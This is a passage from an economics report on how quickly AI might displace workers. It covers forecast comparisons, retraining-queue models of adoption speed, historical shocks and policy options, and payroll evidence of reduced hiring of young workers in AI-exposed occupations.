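| Substantial | 3.8% | Moderate | 2.6% |
| Extreme | 8.0% | Rapid | 3.3% |

The economists' forecast for rapid AI progress is therefore close to the model's substantial scenario. The extreme scenario is far above that forecast and beyond the typical economist's 80% range.

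Most of the remaining difference is about how much people use AI. The survey specified only what AI can do, but the model's extreme scenario also assumes that people use AI for 60% of the tasks it can affect. With the modest scenario's 20% instead, and everything else unchanged, the model's approximate productivity gain drops from 14.4% to 4.8%. The model also leaves out wars, recessions and trade disputes, which economists had to allow for. However, the survey's rapid scenario has more powerful technology than the model, because it includes capable robots and the model has none.

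Economists also seem to expect each use of AI to save little time. They forecast that generative AI would assist with 8% of work hours in 2030 in the slow scenario and 24% in the rapid one. In August 2026, American workers saved about 0.4 hours for each hour they spent using generative AI. At that rate, the extra use in the rapid scenario would save another 6.4% of all work hours, adding about 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over five years. The economists' forecasts of labour productivity growth differ by about as much, at 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.2% in the rapid one.

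The match may be a coincidence, since these are medians of answers to separate questions. But together the forecasts imply that an hour with AI in 2030 would save about as much time as it does now. That would be surprising if AI could do a bookkeeper's or paralegal's whole job, as it can in the rapid scenario.

### How do the forecasts look in late 2026?

AI seems to be ahead of the slow scenario's schedule, at least in software. OpenAI's "automated research intern" often needs help, but it at least roughly meets the slow scenario's standard for software four years early. It falls short of the moderate scenario, where AI can do almost all five-day jobs, and it is not evidence about robots.

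Expectations may have been rising even before then. Karger and colleagues compared their results with a February 2026 round of the institute's regular panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median economist on LEAP gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. The panel has different members, so economists may not have changed their minds. Under the rapid scenario, LEAP's economists expected growth of 3.0% in 2025–29 and 4.0% in 2045–49, about the same as economists in the main survey. LEAP's computer scientists expected 5.0% and 5.5%.

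In LEAP's first round, in 2025, experts on average expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That figure isn't comparable with later estimates, so it doesn't show that experts used to be more optimistic. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out what the figure measured, according to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

So far, AI use at work is closer to what economists predicted. Generative AI's share of American work hours rose from about 3.4% in late 2024 to 5.3% in August 2026. If it keeps rising at that pace, it will reach about 9% at the start of 2030, between the economists' slow forecast of 8% and their overall forecast of 10%. But these figures largely miss the work of AI agents, so if the economists were wrong, their error would be slow to appear in the data.

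## Does a faster transition do more harm if it ends in the same place?

To isolate the effect of speed, an economist has to fix how much work AI eventually takes over and change only how long that takes. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios can't be used for this comparison. Speed matters even when the endpoint is the same, because displaced workers need time to find other work, and training colleges and employers can take only a limited number of them at once.

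### A queue for retraining

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, modelled this situation. AI gradually automates a fixed share of all tasks, each of which employs one worker. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve:

d*a*/d*t* = κ*a*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened, and κ is the speed of adoption. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point and slows again as fewer tasks remain. At the halfway point, the share of workers who lose their jobs each year equals κ times the total share of tasks that will eventually be automated, divided by four.

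As an illustration, suppose AI eventually automates 30% of tasks:

| Illustrative example | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks eventually automated | 30% | 30% |
| Time from 10% to 90% of the way | 22 years | 5.5 years |
| Time from 10% of the way to the peak | 11 years | 2.7 years |
| Peak displacement | 1.5% of tasks a year | 6% of tasks a year |

Suppose also that at most 2% of the workforce can retrain and find new work each year. At the slower speed, displacement never exceeds that limit, so no backlog forms. At the faster speed, displacement exceeds it for nearly six years. If nobody gave up waiting, the backlog would reach 13% of the workforce, and a person joining the queue then would wait about six and a half years.

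In practice, some people would give up. Levy Yeyati divides workers into four groups: those in routine jobs that AI hasn't yet automated, those in non-routine jobs, those who are retraining or searching, and those who have left work for good. Automation moves people from routine jobs into the queue, and they leave it in one of two ways. If *U* is the number of people in the queue, then each year:

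- ρ*U* people move into non-routine jobs
- μ*U* people give up permanently
- the queue grows by the number of newly displaced workers, minus (ρ + μ)*U*

If ρ is 0.20 and μ is 0.05, one in five people who join the queue eventually gives up. If μ doubles to 0.10, one in three does. In the model, μ rises when the queue is crowded and when wages in non-routine jobs fall, since both make staying in the queue less attractive.

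Levy Yeyati concludes that faster adoption raises peak unemployment, makes more people leave work permanently, and lowers non-routine wages during the transition but raises them in the long run. Levy Yeyati also concludes that the best speed for society is slower than the one firms choose, because a firm that automates doesn't bear the harm of making the queue longer for everyone else.

The wage pattern arises because fast adoption sends many retrained workers into non-routine jobs early on, which pushes pay down. Later, so many people have given up that fewer compete for those jobs. (The paper's abstract describes wages as higher first and then lower, but that is the pattern for employment. The proof and the simulations show the reverse for wages.)

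One simulation compares adoption speeds of 0.15 and 1, with AI eventually automating 35% of tasks in both cases. About 7% of the workforce leaves permanently under slow adoption and 15% under fast adoption. Non-routine wages end up 20% below their starting level under slow adoption and 15% below it under fast adoption. Looking only at the pay of people with jobs would therefore give the false impression that faster adoption helped workers.

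### How large a gain would justify the speed?

In the February version, people who stay in the queue find new work at the same rate however many others are waiting, so crowding does harm only by discouraging them. That is odd for a model of a bottleneck. A November rewrite, *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), fixes this by capping how many people can move into new jobs each year. With its standard figures, finding new work takes about a year on average if 1% of the workforce is waiting, and about two years if 5% is.

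The rewrite compares a transition that takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption with one that takes 4.4 years. In both, AI eventually automates 35% of tasks, a tenth of which it has already automated. In the slow transition, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, which is about 2.5% of the whole workforce. In the fast one, 26% of displaced workers leave, or about 8% of the workforce. With half the capacity for retraining, the shares of displaced workers who leave rise to 24% in the slow transition and 45% in the fast one.

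The 8% figure comes from a US government survey that included 1,425 displaced workers. About 4% of those aged 20 to 34 had left the labour force, compared with 18% of those aged 55 to 67. The survey is a snapshot, so some of these people may have returned to work later.

Speed also has a benefit in this version, which is that the economy becomes more productive sooner. The fast transition brings the full gain forward by about six years on average. Levy Yeyati therefore calculated how large the gain has to be for the faster transition to be worthwhile:

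| Most people who can move into new jobs each year | Gain needed to raise welfare | Gain needed to raise market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% of the workforce | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% (standard case) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The gain is a one-off rise in labour productivity, not a yearly growth rate. The required gain is lower for welfare than for output because welfare includes the free time of people who have stopped working, valued at 58% of their lost earnings. The 58% figure comes from an experiment in which job applicants chose between combinations of pay and hours. At the lowest capacities, the required gain falls slightly because so many people give up even when adoption is slow.

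Estimates of the actual gain vary too much to settle the question. Figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) imply gains of 4.1% to 9.4% over ten years. On the welfare measure, a 9.4% gain would justify the faster transition at every capacity in the table, but a 4.1% gain would do so only at the highest capacity. The gain needed on this measure also depends on what share of tasks AI eventually automates. In the standard case, it falls from 7.2% to 3.8% if AI automates 25% of tasks, and rises to 9.9% if AI automates 45%.

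Levy Yeyati had no measurement of how many displaced workers the economy can absorb in a year, so the ceilings are assumptions. The model still gives good reason to think that speed harms displaced workers, but it can't show whether any particular speed is too fast.

### Is the comparison fair to speed?

Assuming that fast and slow transitions end in the same place isolates the effect of speed, but it also rules out any extra gains from speed. Fast AI progress might produce technologies that slow progress would not reach for generations, if at all. It might also automate more jobs, so dropping the assumption could make a fast transition look better or worse.

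More seriously, both versions leave out most of the ways automation helps the workers it doesn't replace. In Korinek and colleagues' model, demand for builders and carers rises as the economy gets richer, which raises their pay. In Levy Yeyati's main model, automation doesn't raise demand in the jobs displaced workers move into, so each new arrival pushes pay down. Levy Yeyati acknowledges in the February version that this exaggerates the fall in wages and the number of people who permanently leave the workforce, and so overstates the case for slowing adoption. In an extension where the economy also creates new tasks, fewer people leave permanently and the best speed of adoption is higher.

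The model's omission of aging works in the other direction. In a slow transition, many people could keep their jobs until they retired, while young people chose other work. If careers last about 45 years, roughly half of the people in the affected jobs at the start would reach retirement during a 22-year transition, compared with only about an eighth during a transition of five and a half years.

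The strongest argument for a faster transition is that it could help people who aren't in the queue. Suppose AI leads to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. In the illustrative example, the faster path reaches its halfway point about eight years earlier. If the treatments also arrived eight years earlier, they would save 800,000 more people. Similarly, if a 10% rise in everyone's income came six years earlier, each person would gain more than half a year's income in total.

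Medical research and office work don't have to change at the same speed. A government could approve AI-designed drugs quickly while giving companies reasons to automate clerical jobs gradually. The lives saved by faster medical research are therefore a good argument against slowing AI in general but a weak one against slowing layoffs. Lost income is a stronger argument against slowing layoffs, because much of the income gain from AI comes from doing the same work with fewer people.

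A short transition also means a shorter period of uncertainty. Over 22 years, a 30-year-old might retrain as a bookkeeper and then as a claims adjuster, and lose both jobs to AI. If most of the change is over in six years, the same person could wait to see which jobs survive and then train once, provided they had something to live on in the meantime. Levy Yeyati's model can't capture this, because its workers know exactly how the transition will unfold.

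### What happened after earlier shocks?

The surge of imports from China after 2000 is the best-studied recent shock to American workers. It eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs by 2007, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). The losses were modest for the country as a whole but fell heavily on areas that made furniture, textiles and similar goods.

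By 2013, new jobs outside manufacturing had fully replaced the lost ones in the affected areas, but they went mostly to young people and immigrants, and many were in low-paid services such as shops and restaurants. The share of local people with a job stayed low because the population grew faster than employment.

The original workers fared much worse than the places where they lived. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their pay grew more slowly than that of similar workers elsewhere. Few moved into other industries, and they became less likely to move to another area. Manufacturing workers who started in the top third of American earners had nearly caught up by 2019, but those in the middle third became more likely to fall into the bottom third.

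These findings support Levy Yeyati's assumption that people adjust slowly. They also suggest that the model leaves out the most common outcome, since people can leave its queue only by finding a new kind of job or exiting permanently. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) shows that exposed workers were more likely to stop working, but that on average the lasting damage also included lower earnings among people who still had jobs. Measuring only labour force participation would therefore understate the harm from a fast transition.

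Studies of the China shock compare areas with large and small shocks, not fast and slow shocks of the same size, so they can't isolate the effect of speed. Evidence on what happens when many people are looking for work at once comes closer. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next two decades, the men lost an average of 1.4 years' worth of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%.

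A layoff thus costs a worker twice as much when many other people are looking for work. Some of the difference probably comes from weak demand in recessions, and demand might not be weak in a fast AI transition. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, for example, high unemployment coincides with a boom, so a laid-off analyst would compete with many other job seekers but also benefit from a great deal of new spending.

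Recessions can also make job losses sudden even when the transition is slow. Research cited by AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) suggests that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Employers may adopt the technology gradually and then, when sales fall, lay off the people they no longer need.

In the illustrative 22-year transition, 24% of workers lose their jobs between 10% and 90% of the way through. If nine tenths of those losses came in three recession years, about 7% of the workforce would lose their jobs in each, more than at the peak of the fast transition. The slow path would still be easier to handle, because the queue could shrink between recessions. If it shrank by 2% of the workforce a year, each recession's job losses would take between three and four years to clear.

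### Does retraining work?

Retraining can help displaced workers, but the evidence doesn't show that it would work for millions of them at once. Levy Yeyati used 90,339 records of training under the US Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, a federal programme for job seekers. The records imply that displaced workers aged 20 to 34 took about nine months on average to finish a course and have a job soon afterwards, while those aged 55 to 67 took about eleven. There is no comparison group, so the records don't show how many of these people would have found work without retraining.

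Even a good trial can overstate what a large programme would achieve. A randomised trial in France, which Levy Yeyati cites, found that helping some job seekers made it harder for others to find work, because they were competing for the same jobs. If a course helps ten more people out of every hundred trainees find work, but six of those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else, total employment rises by only four people per hundred trainees. A trial that compares trainees with their competitors would still find a large benefit. This problem is likely to be worse in a fast transition, when more trainees apply for the same vacancies.

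Programmes also miss many of the people they are meant to help. The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance more than 60 years ago for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but it failed to reach many of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

Public retraining would also have to grow enormously to relieve a serious bottleneck. In the standard case of the November model, up to 2.6% of the workforce, or about 4.5 million Americans, can move into new jobs each year. The federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, less than 1% of that number. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since most people who lose a job find another without a government course.

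Under a 1962 law signed by President Kennedy, the United States retrained 1.9 million people over the following decade, according to Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*. Men typically trained as machinists, car mechanics or welders, and women for clerical and administrative jobs. It would be harder to choose courses for a similar programme today, because AI is improving at many kinds of office work at once.

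In another model, from *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), older workers complete retraining less often and give up more often, so a transition at the same speed does more damage as the workforce ages. This fits with Karger and colleagues' survey, in which economists expected modest benefits from a large retraining scheme.

### Why retraining and speed go together

In Levy Yeyati's February model, protecting workers and adopting AI quickly are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, though people often treat them as opposites. Extra training places help most when adoption is fast, and they reduce the harm it does. In the illustrative example, raising the limit on new placements from 2% to 6% of the workforce a year would remove the backlog from the fast transition but achieve nothing in the slow one, where displacement never exceeds 1.5%.

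The November figures support this only in part. Doubling capacity from the standard case cuts the productivity gain needed to justify the faster transition from 7.2% to 3.4%. But if capacity starts very low, tripling it from 0.44% to 1.31% raises the gain needed from 7.6% to 9.0%. With almost no capacity, many people give up at either speed. Slightly more capacity can keep many of them from giving up in a slow transition, but not in a fast one. A country with very weak support for displaced workers could therefore have a stronger reason to slow down after making some progress on retraining.

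A faster transition also gives governments less time to respond. In the illustrative example, displacement peaks less than three years after adoption is 10% complete at the faster speed, compared with eleven years at the slower speed. At the faster speed, a government that waited for clear evidence of job losses before hiring instructors and opening courses might not have places ready until after the peak.

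### Wage insurance, income support or slower adoption?

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. It doesn't require classrooms, and it addresses the kind of lasting earnings loss that followed the China shock. According to AI Frontiers, an American scheme raised the probability of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits.

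Those results may not carry over to a fast transition. Wage insurance encourages people to accept existing jobs but doesn't create many new ones. If thousands of former office workers apply for the same jobs, some of those hired will only take jobs that other applicants would have got. Wages in the remaining jobs may also fall further, which makes each top-up more expensive. Wage insurance looks best when adoption is slow enough for vacancies to keep up with the number of people losing work.

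AI Frontiers also recommends Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, under which employers cut hours instead of jobs and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany was the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme works well for jobs that will be needed again after a slump. It could spread out layoffs that would otherwise cluster in a recession, but it can't preserve a job for long if AI has permanently taken over the work.

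Income support can keep people in the labour force or draw them out of it, depending on the conditions. Levy Yeyati cites American evidence that 9.3% of people who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks left the labour force in a typical month. Ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit lowered that figure by about half a percentage point. Related research found little effect on how quickly people found jobs. Disability and early retirement benefits can have the opposite effect, because people receive them after they stop looking for work.

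*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) raises the usual worry that generous support weakens the incentive to retrain, and suggests combining short-term payments with longer-term training. The worry is more serious in a slow transition than in a fast one. If all the training places and vacancies are already being filled, a more determined applicant mostly takes a place from someone else, so making people poorer does little to increase the number who find work. But income support doesn't add places either, and it can lengthen the queue by encouraging more people to stay in it.

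The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* argues for both higher unemployment benefits and several kinds of retraining, since nobody knows which will work best. According to Brookings, current American proposals include benefits that replace more of a white-collar worker's higher income. Such benefits would matter most to people with mortgages and other costs they can't cut quickly.

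Slowing adoption addresses the problem before anyone joins the queue. In the November model, one additional displacement at the peak of the slower transition costs society the equivalent of 2.5 years of average earnings. About half of that is the worker's own loss, and the rest falls on other people in the queue. If the employer waits five years, the cost to others drops from 1.29 to 0.46 years of earnings. Economists give less weight to later costs, but that alone would reduce the figure only to about 1.06.

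The usual argument for taxing automation is that employers have no reason to consider these costs. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) finds that temporary taxes on new technology can raise welfare by giving workers more time to adjust. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi) focuses on displaced workers who can't borrow enough to support themselves while they look for new work. If the government can't compensate them fully, slowing automation is better than letting firms choose the speed.

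The case for a tax also depends on where displaced workers go. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. The tax would be hard to administer, because the government would need to know how much each firm had automated. A company could call a layoff a reorganisation, or move the work abroad.

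A tax on all AI use would delay layoffs, but it would also delay cheaper services and useful research. Better retraining and income support would not delay these benefits, so they are the better first choice if governments can build them in time. Slowing adoption makes more sense as a temporary measure when displacement is close to its peak and the queue of displaced workers is already long.

None of these policies is enough for a complete takeoff. Levy Yeyati's standard case leaves 65% of tasks to people, so retrained workers always have other work to move into. If AI took most of those tasks too, training would prepare people for jobs that were also about to disappear, and few people would have wages for wage insurance to top up.

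People would then need an income that doesn't depend on work, such as public payments or a share in the companies that own the AI. According to AI Frontiers, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want governments to start experimenting now with giving citizens capital, because spreading ownership widely would take decades. In a takeoff lasting a few years, a scheme that built up savings gradually would come much too late, so a government would have to transfer existing wealth or pay people directly.

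## Which workers and industries are affected first?

Levy Yeyati's models start with people losing jobs they already have, but American employment data so far show that most people in jobs that AI can partly do have kept them. Employers have, however, hired fewer young people for those jobs, which is less visible than layoffs.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers. It first appeared in August 2025 and was extended a year later with data to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, measured here as how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

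Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed jobs had about 89 in June 2026 and the others had about 110, which is a gap of 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as young people's employment in exposed jobs being 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

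Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy. Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

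The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Separations (resignations and layoffs) also became less common, and for young people the drop was at least as large in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. An age group can shrink without layoffs because its members get older. Suppose a firm has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, hires 25 people aged 22 each year and keeps them all. Each year, 25 workers turn 26 and leave the age group. If the firm starts hiring only 22 a year, after four years the group will be down to 88, even though the firm dismissed no one.

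Unemployment figures for each occupation can miss harm to people trying to enter it. American surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco therefore looked at young people just entering the labour force. The share who found work within a month in the third of occupations most exposed to AI fell by more than three percentage points after November 2023. Layoffs of young workers from those occupations didn't increase.

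Employment of software developers fell sharply at ages 22 to 25, fell modestly in the next-youngest groups and grew among older developers. Customer service employment split by age in much the same way, with declines up to age 30. Age made hardly any difference among stock clerks, who have little exposure to AI. Employment of home health aides grew most among the youngest workers.

In the payroll sample, 65% of women work in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 51% of men. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes most of the difference in AI's apparent effect on young women and men to their different occupations.

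### Textbook knowledge and experience

AI may affect beginners first because they rely more on codified knowledge and less on tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people have written down and can teach from a textbook, such as the rules for valuing a company's stock. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing which branch manager's figures need a second look, comes from practice. Language models learn from text, so they acquire codified knowledge far more easily than tacit knowledge.

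The same task can be the most skilled part of one person's job and the most routine part of another's. An accountant who has just passed the exams offers an employer mainly textbook knowledge. A senior accountant uses that knowledge too but is valuable mostly for judgement. Davis explains in another Dallas Fed analysis, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, that AI can therefore replace the junior accountant while making the senior one more productive.

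The payroll data fit this account only loosely. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the result for tacit knowledge remains after accounting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of work with Anthropic's Claude to find the occupations in which people mostly hand over whole tasks. When an occupation's automation score was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22-to-25-year-olds, four points lower among 26-to-30-year-olds, and almost the same among workers over 40. Occupations with higher augmentation scores had slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

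Davis found a related pattern in pay by comparing beginners with experienced workers in 205 occupations. Experience typically adds about 40% to pay, but it adds less than 10% for fast-food cooks and more than 100% for lawyers, insurance underwriters and credit analysts. Among occupations where experience adds almost nothing, wages grew more slowly after 2022 in those more exposed to AI, but among occupations where experience adds the most, wages seem to have grown slightly faster in the more exposed ones.

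Experienced workers are safer than beginners only while AI can't do the work that requires experience. In a slow takeoff, employers that hire fewer beginners could eventually run short of experienced staff, because people acquire tacit knowledge by starting as beginners. A law firm that halves the number of trainees it hires in 2026 will have far fewer candidates for partner in the late 2030s. In a fast takeoff, AI might learn to do the senior lawyers' work before the firm noticed the shortage, and their jobs could disappear only a few years after the trainees' jobs.

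### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but they don't claim to have measured how much of this gap AI caused. Higher interest rates are one rival explanation, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Accounting for interest rates also leaves the 18-point figure unchanged, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

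Companies may also have cut back because they hired too many people during the pandemic, but that can explain only part of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of the pandemic boom can account for 13 of those points, but not the other 17. Excluding technology firms or computer jobs changes the results little, so a technology slump isn't enough to explain the decline either.

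Some of the early decline probably had other causes. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of adjustments in a February 2026 update.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point difference to nine points, which is only marginally significant. If young graduates are struggling for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI harms young graduates because it has the knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better.

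The payroll sample may also exaggerate what happened nationally. It contains few very small firms, and the main results leave out start-ups. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. Their results differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the bureau changed how it weights the survey.

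Atkinson and Yamco also found a small effect in a different national survey. The most exposed third of occupations employed 16.4% of people aged 20 to 24 in November 2022 and 15.5% in September 2025. Even if everyone accounting for that fall had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured exposure by what people use Claude for as well as by what AI could do. AI could in theory do most tasks in fields such as finance, computing, law and office administration, but people used it for only a fraction of them (Fortune, 2026). Hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds into the most exposed jobs had fallen by about 14% in relative terms. That result was barely statistically significant, and it could also mean that young people were staying in their existing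 jobs or choosing other careers. The study found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers (TechInformed).

*Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, is more sceptical that AI is the main cause of the weak job market. Unemployment rose by a similar amount among young graduates and young people without degrees, although the graduates work in occupations much more exposed to AI. If AI were the main cause, graduates' unemployment should have risen more. The institute also found that 85% of young graduates work in broad types of occupation that have grown since 2023.

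These findings don't rule out an effect on beginners. The growth figures cover workers of all ages, and "professional" jobs include nurses as well as programmers. Young people without degrees may also have struggled for different reasons. But the comparison suggests that AI isn't the main reason young people in general find it hard to get work.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France has also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But firms that reported heavy AI use employed about as many people as other firms. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. The lack of a strong link counts against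 AI as the cause, unless firms hired less because they expected to use AI later.

Some evidence from American states points the other way. The decline among the most exposed young workers was sharpest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in American white-collar industries since about 2024. The size of the effect is uncertain by at least a factor of two, and it's less clear whether anything similar has happened in hospitals, schools and government.

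### Barr's three scenarios

In his February 2026 speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described three ways AI's effects on jobs could develop (Barr, 2026). He treated the speed of AI progress and the speed of adoption together.

In the gradual scenario, AI spreads like earlier major technologies, perhaps a bit faster. Some occupations shrink and new ones appear, but many workers retrain for new jobs or keep jobs that have changed. Unemployment may rise for a while because people's skills don't match the available jobs. Students gradually choose different courses.

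In the rapid scenario, AI agents replace many professional and service workers, while robots and driverless vehicles take over many jobs in manufacturing and transport. Start-ups built around AI displace older firms, and layoffs rise sharply. Most of the remaining work is in a few manual or highly skilled trades and in jobs where customers will pay for human contact. Barr calls this a "jobless boom" because output grows quickly while demand for workers falls.

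In the stalled scenario, AI helps with easy tasks but never manages complex projects, or investment collapses before it can. AI might still become as common as email or search engines without transforming work. The main risk would then be to investors and lenders who had financed unneeded data centres.

Barr thought the evidence fitted the gradual scenario best, since AI had not noticeably affected total employment but might be harming some young workers. The wider gap in the August payroll data is still consistent with that view, but it could also appear in the first years of the rapid scenario, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they can replace everyone else. AI's capabilities look less likely to stall after the progress of 2026, but a shortage of electricity or money could still interrupt its spread.

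Barr also warned that people who start their careers during a temporary disruption can earn less for years because they enter a weak job market. Someone who graduated in 2025 and couldn't find a programming job might still earn less in the 2030s, even if the gradual scenario turned out well for most people.

### Which occupations do economists expect to shrink?

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect workers to be affected in a different order from the one in the payroll data. Each economist saw ten of 43 occupational groups and predicted whether each group would employ more or fewer people in 2030 than in 2025. They were most likely to predict growth for personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the armed forces, and decline for clerks, machine operators and assemblers.

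Most of the economists surveyed expected most kinds of blue-collar work to shrink, but they were evenly divided or more optimistic about white-collar work. Their ranking of occupations hardly changed when they assumed rapid AI progress, though there were too few answers per occupation to detect differences easily. The ranking was also unrelated to a standard measure of exposure to language models. The economists were probably considering ageing, trade and older automation as well as AI. For example, a chatbot can do little of a machine operator's job, but imports and industrial robots have threatened that job for decades.

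Their longer forecasts show the same emphasis:

| Median economist's forecast, as a share of the labour force | 2025 | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and analytical work | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Skilled trades and industrial work | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| Care and service work | 46% | 52.5% | 57% |

The steady share for business and analytical work is surprising because, by the end of 2030 in the rapid scenario, AI is better than any freelance software engineer, customer service agent, paralegal or clerical worker. For the share to stay at 20% for another two decades, cheaper services would have to create much more demand, or employers would have to keep people for reasons other than ability. In the same scenario, superforecasters expected larger but still modest declines, to 16%, and AI experts to 18%.

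Official job projections are also optimistic about many exposed occupations. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) found that the most exposed jobs were mostly white-collar jobs requiring a lot of education, and that many should still grow because AI will help people do them. Exposure therefore predicts changes in work better than it predicts job losses.

### The likely order by sector

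AI can take over work sooner if the output is digital and someone can check it easily. It takes longer if the law requires a licensed person, the work is physical, or customers want to deal with a human. No source ranks all the main sectors on these conditions, so we have to infer much of the order.

Software is likely to change first because programs are digital, automatic tests catch many mistakes, and programmers rarely need a licence. Junior developers are already among the workers whose employment has fallen most. Employment of older developers has grown, perhaps because somebody still has to work out what a customer needs and decide whether the program provides it. Their jobs would be at risk once AI agents could turn a vague request into a working product by themselves.

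Customer service could follow closely. A company can let AI answer a tenth of its customers' questions, compare the complaints with those about human agents, and then increase the share. It can pass difficult cases to a person, and most wrong answers lead to a refund rather than a lawsuit.

Clerical work is similar but varies more, because some clerks handle confidential records or cases that don't fit the rules. Economists expect clerical jobs to be among those with the largest losses by 2030, but recent figures don't yet show a collapse in employment. The Economic Policy Institute found that office and administrative employment fell 7.2% between 2019 and 2026 but grew 2.9% after 2023.

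Law and finance also produce mostly text and numbers, but mistakes can take much longer to appear. A badly written contract may cause no trouble until the companies have a dispute years later. Many decisions need a qualified person's approval, which protects that person's job more than their assistants' jobs. If AI drafts the documents, one lawyer might supervise work that used to need four trainees. Paralegals, trainees and junior analysts are therefore likely to lose work before experienced lawyers and underwriters do.

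In health care, booking, billing and record-keeping will probably change before examinations and surgery. AI could become excellent at diagnosis well before hospitals need fewer doctors, because doctors also examine patients, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for decisions. An ageing population also needs more treatment. If AI makes each nurse 20% more productive while demand for nursing rises by 30%, hospitals need about 8% more nurses.

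Teaching involves a good deal of digital work, such as planning lessons and marking essays, but schools also look after children while their parents are at work. Atkinson and Yamco put school teachers in the middle third of occupations by exposure. Online tutors and people who write course materials are less protected because they mostly supply text and explanation.

Truck drivers are in the same middle third, but their exposure to language models doesn't indicate how soon trucks will drive themselves. That depends on regulators and on how well vehicles handle bad weather, roadworks and unloading. Dispatchers and freight brokers work by phone and computer, so they are likely to be affected before most drivers.

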